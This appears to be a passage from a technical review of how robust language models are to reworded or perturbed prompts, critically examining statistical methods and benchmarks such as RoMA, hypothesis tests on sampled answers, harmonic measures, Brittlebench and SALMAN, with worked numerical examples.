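Levy and Perl cite these figures as evidence that RoMA can be accurate even when the scores aren't normal. The evidence is weaker than it looks because both columns are averages over hundreds of sentences, so large errors on individual sentences could cancel out. If robustness varied between sentences with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the random choice of 500 sentences alone would typically move the average by about 0.4 points, which is more than the observed differences of 0.17 and 0.10. An ordinary count would probably agree about as well.

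### What plain counting can establish

Counting flips works whatever the distribution of the runner-up scores, as long as the evaluator draws the variants independently. If the true flip rate is p, the chance of seeing no flips in n draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With 1,000 draws and no flips, the bound is about 0.3%. One flip raises it to 0.47%, and five flips raise it to 1.05%. A bound of one in a million would require about three million draws without a flip.

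These bounds apply to one sentence at a time. A sentence with a true flip rate of 0.3% has a 5% chance of showing no flips in 1,000 draws. If all 1,821 sentences in SST-2's test set had that rate, about 91 would look perfectly stable.

When scores aren't normally distributed, Levy and Perl suggest either testing every possible variant or redefining the allowed changes until the scores become normal, for example by switching from typos to words with similar embeddings. Redefining the changes makes the calculation valid again, but it no longer measures robustness to the original changes. A certificate that covers synonyms is of little use to customers who mistype. Plain counting would still apply to the original changes, though it can't give very small bounds.

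To certify a whole system, Levy and Perl average the scores of many inputs and apply Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far such an average is likely to be from the true value. The inequality holds for any distribution of values between 0 and 1, but its bound is very conservative. After 1,000 draws without a flip, the bound is 3.9% instead of 0.3%.

The difference becomes extreme for rare failures. Levy and Perl discuss an emergency braking system with a target failure probability of one in a billion and a confidence level of 99%. They note that developers can use the inequality to calculate the sample size in advance. In this case, it requires about 2.3 quintillion images, even if the estimated failure rate is zero. Counting would require about 4.6 billion images without a single failure. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is conservative and could prevent developers from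 certifying models that are safe enough.

### Every score depends on how the variants are drawn

RoMA's formula allows any distribution of changes, but the evaluator has to choose one, and the result measures robustness only under that distribution. For the best BERT checkpoint, the failure rate is 2.82% with word swaps and 5.39% with typos.

The score also depends on how many words each variant changes. Suppose a review has ten replaceable words, only one of which is decisive, and half of that word's substitutes flip the label. Changing one random word per variant flips the label in 5% of variants, while changing three flips it in 15%. The score therefore falls from 95% to 85% for the same model and review.

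The evaluator also chooses how to weight typos. Equal weights make "delighq" as likely a misspelling of "delight" as "delighr", although R is next to T on an English keyboard and Q is not. People also leave out letters or type them in the wrong order, and a test that only replaces letters doesn't cover those errors. To estimate how often customers will encounter a flipped answer, an evaluator would have to sample each typo about as often as customers make it.

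The 0.3% bound also applies only to the kind of variant sampled, so 1,000 typos that leave the answer unchanged give no bound on how often synonyms would change it. Levy and Perl warn that a random sample can miss a narrow group of severe failures and make an unsafe system look safe.

### Monitoring a model in use

*Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2026), the peer-reviewed version of the language-model work, examines whether RoMA could be put to a different use, monitoring a model while it runs. Such a monitor could score each incoming text and send the unstable ones to a person. Levy and colleagues present this as a feasibility case study, and the main evidence for RoMA's accuracy is still its agreement with exact methods to within 1%.

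In live use, new customer messages have no labels, so the monitor can measure only stability, whereas the SST-2 averages combine stability and accuracy.

The monitor would also need a rule for texts whose scores aren't normally distributed. On SST-2, the rule would have applied to about one sentence in five for the best checkpoint and one in four for the final one. The monitor could simply count flips for these texts, and counting may be enough for all texts if the aim is only to catch very unstable ones. If a text's answer flips on 20% of its variants, there is only about a 1% chance that 20 randomly drawn variants will include no flips.

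## How can a real change in free text be told from sampling noise?

A chatbot usually draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same prompt produces different answers on different runs. This variation is sampling noise. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a headache, corrects a typo in the question and asks again. If one answer recommends rest and the other a visit to the doctor, the typo may be responsible, but asking the original question twice could also have produced those two answers.

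RoMA and plain counting work with a fixed list of labels, which free text doesn't have. Two answers can also differ in wording but not in content, such as "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy". An evaluator therefore has to sample several answers to each prompt and decide how similar any two of them are.

### Comparing two sets of answers

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, turn this into a hypothesis test that needs only the model's text output and a separate embedding model. The null hypothesis, which the test tries to reject, is

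H₀: D_x = D_x′

D_x is the probability distribution over all possible answers to the original prompt x, and D_x′ is the distribution for the changed prompt x′. Under H₀, the change has no effect on the probability of any answer. Nobody can compute these distributions in full, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token answers.

The evaluator instead samples k answers to each prompt. The embedding model turns each answer into a vector, and the cosine similarity of two vectors serves as the similarity s of the two answers. This gives two sets of numbers:

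P₀ = { s(y_i, y_j) }, for all pairs of answers to the original prompt

P₁ = { s(y_i, y′_j) }, for all pairs of one answer to the original prompt and one to the changed prompt

P₀ shows how much the answers vary through sampling noise alone. If the change has no effect, P₁ should look much the same. The test measures the difference by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergence of each set from their midpoint:

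ω = ½ KL(P₀ ‖ M) + ½ KL(P₁ ‖ M), with M = ½(P₀ + P₁)

ω is the effect size, an estimate of how much the answers have changed. With base-2 logarithms, it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no values in common.

To find out whether ω is larger than chance would produce, the evaluator pools all 2k answers, splits them at random into two groups of k and recalculates ω. A computer repeats this B times. If H₀ is true, the real grouping is just one more random split, and its ω shouldn't stand out. The p-value is

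p = (1 + number of random splits with ω at least as large as the observed one) / (1 + B)

A p-value of 0.02 means that a difference at least this large would appear in about 2% of tests if the change had no effect. The shuffling reuses the answers already sampled, so it requires no further calls to the model.

The evaluator must shuffle the answers, not the similarity scores. One odd answer lowers the scores of every pair it belongs to, so the scores are not independent, and shuffling them can make a difference look more significant than it is. *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, describes shuffling the scores. The conference version corrects this.

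### An example with ten answers

Suppose an evaluator samples five answers to the original prompt and five to the changed one. All five original answers recommend rest. One of the new answers recommends rest, and the other four recommend seeing a doctor. For simplicity, two answers have a similarity of 1 if they make the same recommendation and 0 otherwise. Every pair of original answers matches, but only 5 of the 25 pairs with one answer from each prompt do, which gives an ω of 0.61.

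There are 252 ways to split ten answers into a first and second group of five. The table sorts these splits by the number of "doctor" answers in the first group.

| "Doctor" answers in first group | Splits | Matching pairs within first group | Matching pairs across groups | ω |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 100% | 20% | 0.61 |
| 1 | 60 | 60% | 44% | 0.02 |
| 2 | 120 | 40% | 52% | 0.01 |
| 3 | 60 | 40% | 44% | 0.001 |
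| 4 | 6 | 60% | 20% | 0.12 |

Only six of the 252 splits reach 0.61, so the p-value is 6/252, or 0.024.

If the evaluator treats the changed prompt as the original, the same ten answers give an ω of 0.12 and a p-value of 0.048 (bottom row). The result depends on which prompt is treated as the original because the test never compares the answers to the changed prompt with one another.

ω can miss a large change. Suppose the original prompt leads to "rest" half the time and the changed prompt leads to it every time. Two original answers match half the time, and so do an original and a changed answer, so with many samples ω is close to zero. Running the test in both directions would catch this case.

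Two similarity scores are rarely exactly equal. If no score appeared in both sets, ω would be 1 whatever the prompts, so the evaluator has to group the scores into intervals before calculating ω. Rauba and colleagues don't specify how wide their intervals are.

### Testing many variants

An evaluator who tests 20 harmless variants at the 5% level has up to a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent. Rauba and colleagues suggest the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of the 20 tests needs a p-value below 0.0025 to count as significant. The correction remains valid when all the tests share the same original answers.

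A stricter threshold requires more answers. In the example above, even a complete switch from "rest" to "doctor" would give a p-value of 2/252, or 0.008, so a test with five answers per prompt could never meet the threshold. According to Rauba and colleagues' approximation, an 80% chance of detecting a given effect requires about 1.9 times as many answers per prompt when testing 20 variants as when testing one.

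The number of tests grows quickly if the evaluator wants to know which words matter. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) replaces the tokens of a prompt with their nearest neighbours in an embedding space and compares the resulting sets of answers. It presents the method as an exploratory tool.

### Significant but trivial

Almost any change to a prompt shifts the probabilities of the answers slightly, so H₀ is almost never exactly true. Suppose 20% of the answers to a question recommend a doctor, and an added comma raises this to 22%. The table gives the p-value from a two-proportion test if the samples show exactly 20% and 22%.

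| Answers per prompt | p-value |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 0.27 |
| 10,000 | 0.0005 |

The comma has the same small effect in every row, and only the sample size changes. With the simple matching rule from the example above, the true ω is about 0.0001. If the comma had raised the share from 20% to 80%, ω would be about 0.10. An evaluator who can draw many samples should therefore decide in advance how large an effect matters.

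*Testing for LLM response differences* (2025) gives the example of two prompts, "RA Fisher was a statistician. Was he great?" and "R.A. Fisher was a statistician. Was he a great man?" The paper treats the difference in wording as irrelevant, yet responses to such pairs can test as significantly different. This example is debatable, since "a great man" may invite a judgement of Fisher's character, including his support for eugenics. The paper proposes a more useful null hypothesis, that the change has no more effect than a harmless rewording would.

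*Compared to What?* (2026) applies both standards to medical triage. It changes the style of patient descriptions, for example by making the language uncertain or colourful, and compares the effect with repeated sampling of the unchanged prompt. Both of these styles shifted the answers by more than sampling noise on all three triage tasks, for both models tested, after a Bonferroni correction for 12 tests. However, only some of the paper's changes had effects that stood out from those of ordinary paraphrases. An effect that exceeds sampling noise but not the effect of paraphrasing shows that the model is sensitive to wording in general, not to that particular change.

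### Roles, patients and other models

Rauba and colleagues tried their test on nine models. They repeated the experiments with five random seeds but don't report k, the number of answers per prompt. Without k, a non-significant result is hard to interpret, because it could mean that the model is stable or that the sample was too small.

In one study, researchers put an instruction such as "Act as a doctor" in front of a healthcare question. They expected four medical roles to leave the answers unchanged and four other roles, such as a comedian and a child, to change them. The table counts the roles with a p-value below 0.05.

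| Model | Medical roles (of 4) | Other roles (of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-2 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3 | 0 |
| SmolLM-135M | 1 | 1 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 1 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0 | 0 |
| MagicPrompt | 0 | 0 |

Rauba and colleagues conclude that the larger models behave as expected and the smaller ones don't. But Llama-3.1-8B, which they count as small, did as well as GPT-3.5. Of the 72 tests, 18 gave significant results. Chance alone would give three or four, so at least some of the shifts are real. But the p-values are uncorrected, and with a Bonferroni correction for the eight roles, at least two of GPT-3.5's three results would no longer be significant.

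For the role of a conference reviewer, the effect size ω was 0.28 for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B, but it was significant only for the first two. Two finite sets of scores never match exactly, so ω is above zero even for two batches of answers to the same prompt. Reporting this same-prompt ω as a baseline next to each result would show how much of the 0.28 is noise.

Another study used descriptions of patients and asked for recommendations on heart disease under British guidelines. The advice should change after an important edit, such as a cholesterol level that puts the patient in another risk group, but not after an irrelevant one, such as a different name. Rauba and colleagues report on their conference poster what share of the important edits the test detected when they set the threshold to allow a given share of false alarms on the irrelevant ones.

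| Model | Detected at 1% false alarms | At 5% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2% | 23% | 34% |
| Phi-3-mini | 5% | 15% | 35% |
| SmolLM-135M | 4% | 15% | 43% |
| Llama-3-8B | 2% | 9% | 35% |
| MagicPrompt | 0% | 9% | 15% |
| GPT-2 | 1% | 6% | 25% |
| GPT-3.5 | 1% | 4% | 17% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2% | 2% | 42% |

These rates are low. Random guessing would detect 20% of the important changes at a 20% false alarm rate, and GPT-3.5 and MagicPrompt fall below that. The model could be ignoring a patient's cholesterol, or the test could be missing the change in its advice, and we can't tell which from these results. Rauba and colleagues' published sample answers are all long lists of similar general advice, such as stopping smoking and eating well, so one changed recommendation might barely change the embedding. It is also hard to believe that SmolLM, with 135 million parameters, handles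 the guidelines better than GPT-3.5.

The test can also compare different models on the same prompt. Only Llama-3.1-8B and SmolLM gave answers significantly different from GPT-4's, both with an average p-value of 0.02. GPT-2 did not (0.10), and neither did MagicPrompt (0.37), a small model trained to write prompts for an image generator. A test that can't distinguish MagicPrompt's medical answers from GPT-4's has very little power, at least with this sample size and embedding. All eight p-values are identical to those in the 2024 version, which describes the faulty shuffling. Either the program was already shuffling the answers correctly, or these figures predate the correction.

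The 2024 version, unlike the conference paper, also includes a study of paraphrased questions. The share of paraphrases that significantly shifted the answers was 5% for GPT-3.5, 15% for GPT-4, 25% for Llama-3.1-8B and 45% for MagicPrompt. Rauba and colleagues read this as a sign that more capable models are more robust. However, the GPT-4 figure has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points across runs, and the share for GPT-2 was 18%, lower than for Llama-3.1-8B.

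Longer prompts made shifts harder to detect. At 300 tokens, all four non-medical roles had a significant effect, but at 800 or 900 tokens, none of the eight roles did. A short instruction may influence the model less when a long text follows it, or the embedding may separate answers to longer prompts less well.

### The harmonic measure

An older approach compares a model's answer with the average of its answers to nearby inputs. A function is harmonic if its value at each point equals the average of its values on any small sphere around that point. The steady temperature inside a metal plate has this property. *Harmonic Machine Learning Models are Robust* (Kersting, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses departures from harmonicity as a warning sign of instability. The method needs no correct labels, so it can monitor a model in use.

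*Harmonic LLMs are Trustworthy* (2024) extends the idea to language models. It sets the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses tokens, to zero, so the model always takes the most probable token. This removes most of the sampling noise instead of measuring it, but only works if the provider lets users set the temperature. The method embeds the model's answers to the original prompt and to ten slightly changed versions, then averages the embeddings of the ten answers to the changed prompts. The measure γ (gamma) is the gap between the original answer's embedding and this average.

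People then judged a selection of the answers. Answers with low γ tended to be trustworthy, and looking for high γ turned up fabricated ones. γ can help decide which answers to check first, but like other measures of stability, it doesn't show whether an answer is correct.

The theory also has a gap, because a function can be harmonic and still change very quickly. For example, f(x) = 1000x is harmonic. Moving x by 0.01 in either direction changes the result by 10, but the two changes cancel in the average. Similarly, if half the variants lead a chatbot to recommend a higher dose of a drug and the other half a lower one, the average embedding could stay close to that of the original answer. Averaging the distances between the original answer and each variant's answer would avoid this cancellation.

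By October 2026, no published work appears to have built on the language-model version, though other work still uses consistency as a sign of credibility. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) samples 30 answers to an original prompt and 30 to a version with added context, for each of 26 models. On school-level statistics questions, the added context did not systematically raise or lower the number of correct answers. The paper notes that this doesn't prove that each individual change is neutral.

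### When do two answers mean the same thing?

Both the hypothesis test and γ depend on the embedding model. Rauba and colleagues assume that this model preserves meaning, so that if people find two pairs of answers equally similar, the distance between the vectors is the same in both pairs. They repeated the study of roles with four embedding models. An asterisk in the table marks a p-value below 0.05.

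| Role | Ada | Jasper | Stella | Kalm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0.21 | 0.07* | 0.07* | 0.03* |
| Medical supervisor | 0.17 | 0.09* | 0.08* | 0.05* |
| Robot from the future | 0.26* | 0.04* | 0.04* | 0.05* |
| Comedian | 0.24 | 0.36* | 0.31* | 0.23* |
| Child | 0.33* | 0.48* | 0.41* | 0.35* |

With Ada, the embedding model behind most of the published results, no medical role has a significant effect, but all eight roles do with each of the other three embeddings, Jasper, Stella and Kalm. Depending on the embedding, an evaluator could report that the word "doctor" affects the language model's responses or that it doesn't. The effect sizes are more informative, because Jasper, Stella and Kalm all give a far higher ω for the child than for the doctor. But the robot has a smaller effect than the doctor with Jasper and Stella, which differs from the result with Ada.

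Whether a change is significant also depends on how the distance between the two sets of answers is measured. None of the medical roles was significant with the Jensen–Shannon divergence and two other measures, but all of them were with three versions of the energy distance. These results are opposite, although Rauba and colleagues describe their results as comparatively consistent across measures.

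The p-value is still valid as a test of H₀ with any similarity function, because shuffling produces false alarms at the stated rate when the change has no effect on the answers. But a poor embedding leads the test to miss real changes or detect unimportant ones. Rauba and colleagues interpret a significant result as a shift in meaning, but embeddings also respond to tone, length and format. If a chatbot acting as a comedian gives the same medical advice with jokes added, the result could still be significant.

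The opposite error, treating a real change as noise, is more dangerous. "You can take this drug with alcohol" and "You cannot take this drug with alcohol" differ by one syllable and give opposite advice. As with "good" and "bad", their embeddings may be close, because the sentences share a subject and nearly all their words.

Suppose the embeddings of an answer and its reversal have a cosine similarity of 0.95, while any two differently worded versions of the same correct advice have a similarity of 0.85. If five of ten variants reverse the original answer and the other five repeat it exactly, the angle between the original embedding and the average is about 9 degrees. If all ten variants give the correct advice in different words, the angle is about 24 degrees. The harmonic measure, γ, is this angle, and a lower value means greater stability, so it would rate the contradictory answers as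 more stable. These similarities are invented, but *Harmonic LLMs are Trustworthy* contains a similar case, in which conflicting wrong answers get a lower γ than sound answers that vary in wording.

The hypothesis test can fail in the same way. If a changed prompt adds "not" to every answer and the wording already varies a lot, the similarities between original and changed answers will look much like those among the original answers. More samples help only if adding "not" changes the embeddings. Replacing embeddings with the word-overlap score BLEU doesn't solve the problem, because a sentence and its negation share most of their words. Rauba and colleagues tried BLEU and advise against it because it reacts strongly to small changes in wording.

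For questions with a clear decision, such as whether a patient should see a doctor, an evaluator can extract the decision from each answer and compare how often it occurs, without using embeddings. For longer answers, a second language model can judge whether two answers contradict each other. It would probably catch most reversals caused by "not", but it also makes mistakes, so someone would have to check a sample of its judgements by hand.

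## How stable are recent models when prompts are reworded?

Multiple-choice answers are easier to compare than free-text answers because each question has one correct letter. An evaluator can apply the same harmless change, such as adding typos, to thousands of existing questions and count the answers that switch from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Since the same change is reused, nobody has to search each question for a wording that makes the model fail.

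### Four groups of changes

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested two commercial models (GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5) and six open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. Its main results cover six multiple-choice datasets, including MMLU and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

Word-level changes add typos or spaces, delete common words, or merge and split words. Padding puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt. Augmentation adds text such as an emotional appeal or a persona for the model to adopt. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases by rewording each question. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell under the most damaging change in each group, averaged over the six datasets, for six of the eight models.

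| Model | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Word-level changes lowered every model's score by at least six points, and the commercial models did not do clearly better than the open ones. However, the default setting gives each word a 50% chance of a typo, so the questions contain far more errors than a customer would be likely to make. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning, so it can probably do better than its results here. Paraphrases hardly affected most models, possibly because GPT-4o's rewording made the questions more uniform and so easier to read.

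*Brittlebench* reports in its abstract that average performance falls by as much as about 21%. This appears to be the 21.6-point drop for Llama 3.1 8B, whose accuracy fell from 43.5% to 21.9% when the prompt was surrounded by quotation marks. When the prompt also contained worked examples, the quotation marks lowered accuracy to 10.7%. Random guessing on four-option questions would score about 25%, so a lack of knowledge can't explain this result. The scoring program accepts an answer only if its letter is inside a specified tag, and the quotation marks may have caused the model to break that rule. If so, part of the reported drop comes from formatting errors that a human reader might not notice.

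When Romanou and colleagues split words in the prompts for programming problems, the models copied the broken words into their code, which then didn't run even where the logic was sound.

### How often does the ranking change?

A single change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases, counting even a swap between two neighbours. The rank correlation with the original order is more informative because it reflects how far models moved. For six models, one swap between neighbours gives a correlation of 0.94, and one model moving three places gives 0.66. Without worked examples in the prompt, adding spaces around punctuation gave an average correlation of 0.91, while padding with quotation marks or line breaks gave 0.63 to 0.67. Most rewordings would therefore not change a buyer's choice between a strong and a weak model, but they could easily reverse a choice between two models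 a point or two apart.

### Difficult questions and unstable ones

A model's answers can vary because some questions are harder than others or because rewording a question changes the result. Romanou and colleagues separate these two sources of variation. In this invented example, 1 means a correct answer and 0 means a wrong one.

| Question | Wording A | Wording B | Wording C | Wording D | Average | Variance within question |
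|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | | |

The total variance of the sixteen results is 0.25, and it splits into two parts:

Var(Y) = V_item + V_prompt

V_item is the variance of the four question averages, which is 0.125. V_prompt is the average of the variances in the last column, also 0.125. The brittleness score is V_prompt divided by the sum of V_item and V_prompt, which is 50% here.

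Accuracy is 50% for every wording, so an evaluator who compared the accuracy of A and C would miss that questions 2 and 3 flipped in opposite directions. A second model that always got questions 1 and 2 right and the others wrong would have the same accuracy but a brittleness of zero.

Wording accounted for roughly half of the variance in most of the open models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. These shares are upper bounds, because Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so V_prompt includes any sampling noise. The score also stays the same when a model switches from one wrong answer to another, which would count as a change under the definition of local robustness.

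High brittleness doesn't necessarily mean that many questions are unstable. Suppose a model always answers 99 of 100 questions correctly and gets the last one right in half of its wordings. Its brittleness is 50%, because there is hardly any other variance. A weaker model that is always right on 45 questions, always wrong on 45 and unstable on ten has a brittleness of only 10%. This may partly explain why wording accounts for over half of the variance on MMLU, where strong models now get most questions right. Anyone comparing models should look at V_prompt as well as brittleness.

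### A score for each prompt

Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy*, start from the individual prompt. Their framework, the Stability-Aware Generalization Objective, measures how far a model's behaviour on each variant departs from its behaviour on the original. For prompt i and one measure of behaviour, the score is

s(i) = √( (1/n) · Σ Δ(i, v)² ), summed over the n variants v

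Δ is the change in the measure, divided by a fixed number so that it lies roughly between −1 and 1. Squaring stops positive and negative changes from cancelling. If two of four variants don't change the answer and the other two change it by 0.4 and 0.8, the score is 0.45, compared with a plain average of 0.3.

The variants fall into three families. Social register variants use eleven levels of politeness, from insults to profuse thanks. Surface noise variants change spacing, punctuation and capital letters. Structural variants shorten or lengthen the prompt, or turn a question into an instruction.

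Omar and colleagues measure behaviour along four axes:

- Activation geometry compares hidden states across all layers.
- Generation consistency compares the new answer with the original one, using BLEU for wording and BERTScore for meaning.
- Confidence covers the probability of the answer and how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens.
- Mirroring records whether the answer takes on the altered feature of the prompt, for example by growing longer when the prompt does.

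The tests covered eleven models, using 16 prompts from each of six datasets. The table shows the average scores for the five newest models. Higher scores mean less stability.

| Model | BLEU | BERTScore | Mirroring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.837 | 0.178 | 0.384 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.520 | 0.080 | 0.441 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.505 | 0.120 | 0.061 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.414 | 0.056 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.312 | 0.105 | 0.005 |

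A one-sided t-test then checks whether a model's average score exceeds a tolerance of 0.05. All eleven models exceeded it on BLEU and BERTScore. All eight open models also exceeded it on mirroring, but none of the three commercial models did. The BLEU result is unsurprising because harmless rewording strongly affects BLEU. The BERTScore result depends on the tolerance. GPT-5.4's average is only just above 0.05, and when Omar and colleagues raised the tolerance to 0.10, only four of the eleven models still exceeded it.

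The models' ranking also depends on the measure. Gemini 2.5 Flash is the most stable of the five in wording, and GPT-5.4 is the most stable in meaning. Gemini's BLEU score has a standard deviation of 0.28 across prompts, almost as large as its average, so some of its answers must have hardly changed while others changed a lot. GPT-5.4's BLEU score has a standard deviation of 0.13.

The unstable inputs differed between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a BERTScore instability of 0.188 on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google, and 0.068 on SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions. Gemini's wording changed most on the trivia questions in TriviaQA and least on the general instructions in Alpaca.

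Omar and colleagues also conclude that larger models are no more stable than smaller ones, but part of their evidence is doubtful. They report an overall mirroring score of 0.572 for Llama 3.1 8B, against 0.350 for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. But the 8B model's scores on the six datasets average only 0.41, and because each dataset contributes 16 prompts, the overall score should equal that average.

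### Predicting which wordings will fail

Running every variant would be unnecessary if a program could predict from the text alone which ones a model will answer correctly. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues, 2025) introduces PromptSET, a dataset for testing such predictions. It contains 11,469 questions from TriviaQA and from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral NeMo wrote nine variants of each question and then answered them all.

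Razavi and colleagues tried to predict whether a model would answer a reworded question correctly by asking the model, training a BERT classifier on the questions, and adapting methods that search engines use to predict whether a query will return good results. The best accuracy was 66% on TriviaQA and 71% on HotpotQA. Their other figures imply that the models answered only about 11% of the HotpotQA variants correctly, so always predicting failure would be right about 89% of the time. On TriviaQA, the same rule would reach 52% to 55%, which the classifier beat. Asking the models didn't help much, because Llama predicted success for nearly every question.

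A program could do well on this task by learning which questions are difficult (V_item in the variance split), without learning how wording affects the answers. For example, a question that the model gets wrong in all ten wordings is easy to predict and perfectly stable. A good result therefore would not prove that the program can recognise sensitive prompts. A better target would be the variance within each question, which an evaluator could calculate from the same data.

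### Does the reworded prompt still ask the same thing?

Every result above relies on the assumption that changing the prompt does not alter the correct answer, but one of Razavi and colleagues' examples casts doubt on this. The original question is which city the Blue and White Niles meet at, and the variant has "geographical location" in place of "city". The expected answer is still Khartoum, although "the confluence in Sudan" would be a reasonable answer to the variant. Razavi and colleagues filtered the variants for similarity and invented content, but do not describe any human review.

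Romanou and colleagues checked more thoroughly. They count a change as harmless if the expected answer stays the same and the question keeps the information needed to reach it. GPT-5 judged 2,400 pairs of questions for the four riskiest word-level changes and found five faulty ones, or 0.2%. In one type of error, splitting the phrase "greater than" altered the logic of a question. Three experts also judged a smaller sample, and their verdicts matched GPT-5's 94% of the time. If GPT-5 accepted almost every pair in that sample too, the experts presumably rejected most of the 6% on which they disagreed with it, and the share of harmless changes may be closer to 94% than to 99.8%.

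Even 94% is far better than the word-substitution attacks achieved, probably because a fixed rule, unlike an attack program, doesn't favour changes that flip the label.

For social register and structural rewriting, Omar and colleagues keep a prompt only if all its variants have a BERTScore above 0.85. They assume that surface noise, by construction, doesn't change a prompt's meaning. Their published examples start from the question "Who is the richest person in the world who didn't finish high school?" The shortest variant, "Richest high school dropout?", drops "in the world". The longest adds that the person holds no high school diploma, which would exclude a dropout who earned one later. A different answer to either variant may therefore be correct for that wording.

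Rewriting by another model can lower performance more. Thureck, Kühnen and Jacobowitz (2026), in *PromptResponse*, had a small Mistral model improve the descriptions of 164 programming problems and gave both versions to GPT-4o, ten times each. The average pass rate fell from 89% to 75%. Converting the original text to other formats, such as JSON, made no significant difference. Thureck and colleagues checked only a sample of the rewritten problems and acknowledge that errors may remain. GPT-4o's results suggest that they do, because it failed all ten attempts on 18% of the rewritten problems, compared with 4% of the originals. If the new wording had only made the model less reliable, more problems should have had mixed results. One would expect consistent failure if the rewriting had removed or changed a requirement.

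## How do the costs grow with inputs, variants and model size?

Testing a few hundred reworded prompts takes little compute, but an evaluator may have to score hundreds of thousands of texts or repeat a test for every new version of a model. The resources needed depend on how many times the model must run per input, what other computation the method requires, how much time people spend and what access the model's owner grants. The SALMAN score needs one run per text. Random sampling can need a thousand runs per text, which is more than a fast adversarial search uses on a short review.

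### SALMAN: one pass per text, then two graphs

Cheng and colleagues claim that computing the SALMAN score takes near-linear time, which means that doubling the number of texts slightly more than doubles the work. Comparing every pair of texts would be much slower. MNLI has about 393,000 texts, which form about 77 billion pairs, and doubling the dataset would quadruple the number of pairs. The table shows how the work grows at each stage for n texts, where d is the average number of edges per text and m is the number of vectors used to estimate resistances.

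| Stage | Growth of the work |
|---|---|
| Run the model on each text | n |
| Link each text to its nearest neighbours | n · log n |
| Estimate resistances and prune the graphs | n · d · m |
| Compute the scores | n · d |

The neighbour search follows links from text to text towards closer vectors instead of checking all pairs, so it can miss a few true neighbours. To estimate resistances, the program starts with a random list of numbers, one per text, and repeatedly multiplies it by the matrix of edges. Each multiplication uses every edge once and yields one of the m vectors. According to Cheng and colleagues' proof, m needs to grow only about as fast as the logarithm of n. The last stage goes through every edge once more.

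They often leave d out of the formula because it is small in sparse graphs. But they link each text to 10 to 70 neighbours, depending on the test, so the same dataset can take up to about seven times as much work in the last two stages. They also leave the model runs out of the analysis but include them in the reported times.

| Dataset | Texts | Total time (seconds) | Seconds per 1,000 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
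| RTE | 2,500 | 12 | 4.8 |
| SST-2 | 67,000 | 642 | 9.6 |
| QNLI | 105,000 | 736 | 7.0 |
| MNLI | 393,000 | 6,060 | 15.4 |

These times are short enough for practical use, but they don't clearly support the claim of near-linear growth. MNLI has 3.7 times as many texts as QNLI and takes 8.2 times as long. If time grew in proportion to n · log n, where n is the number of texts, MNLI would take 4.2 times as long, and if it grew with the number of pairs, 14 times as long.

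Differences in text length, hardware or the number of neighbours might explain part of the excess. Cheng and colleagues don't name the model or hardware behind these times, or give separate times for the model runs and the graph stages. Text length alone can't explain the pattern, because SST-2 took longer per text than QNLI despite having shorter texts. Timing one model on random subsets of MNLI with the same settings would be a better test.

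"Near-linear" also refers only to the number of texts. A pass through a model takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 7 billion parameters needs about 64 times as much computation per text as BERT, which has 110 million. Computation in the graph stages grows more slowly with model size because it depends on the length of the vectors, which is 768 numbers for BERT and 4,096 for LLaMA-7B. With a large enough model, the model runs account for most of the computation, and the number of runs per input becomes a good guide to the total.

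### Up to a thousand runs per sentence

For the word-swap test on SST-2, Levy and colleagues generated up to 1,000 variants of each of 1,821 sentences, so RoMA needed up to

1,821 × 1,000 = 1,821,000 model runs

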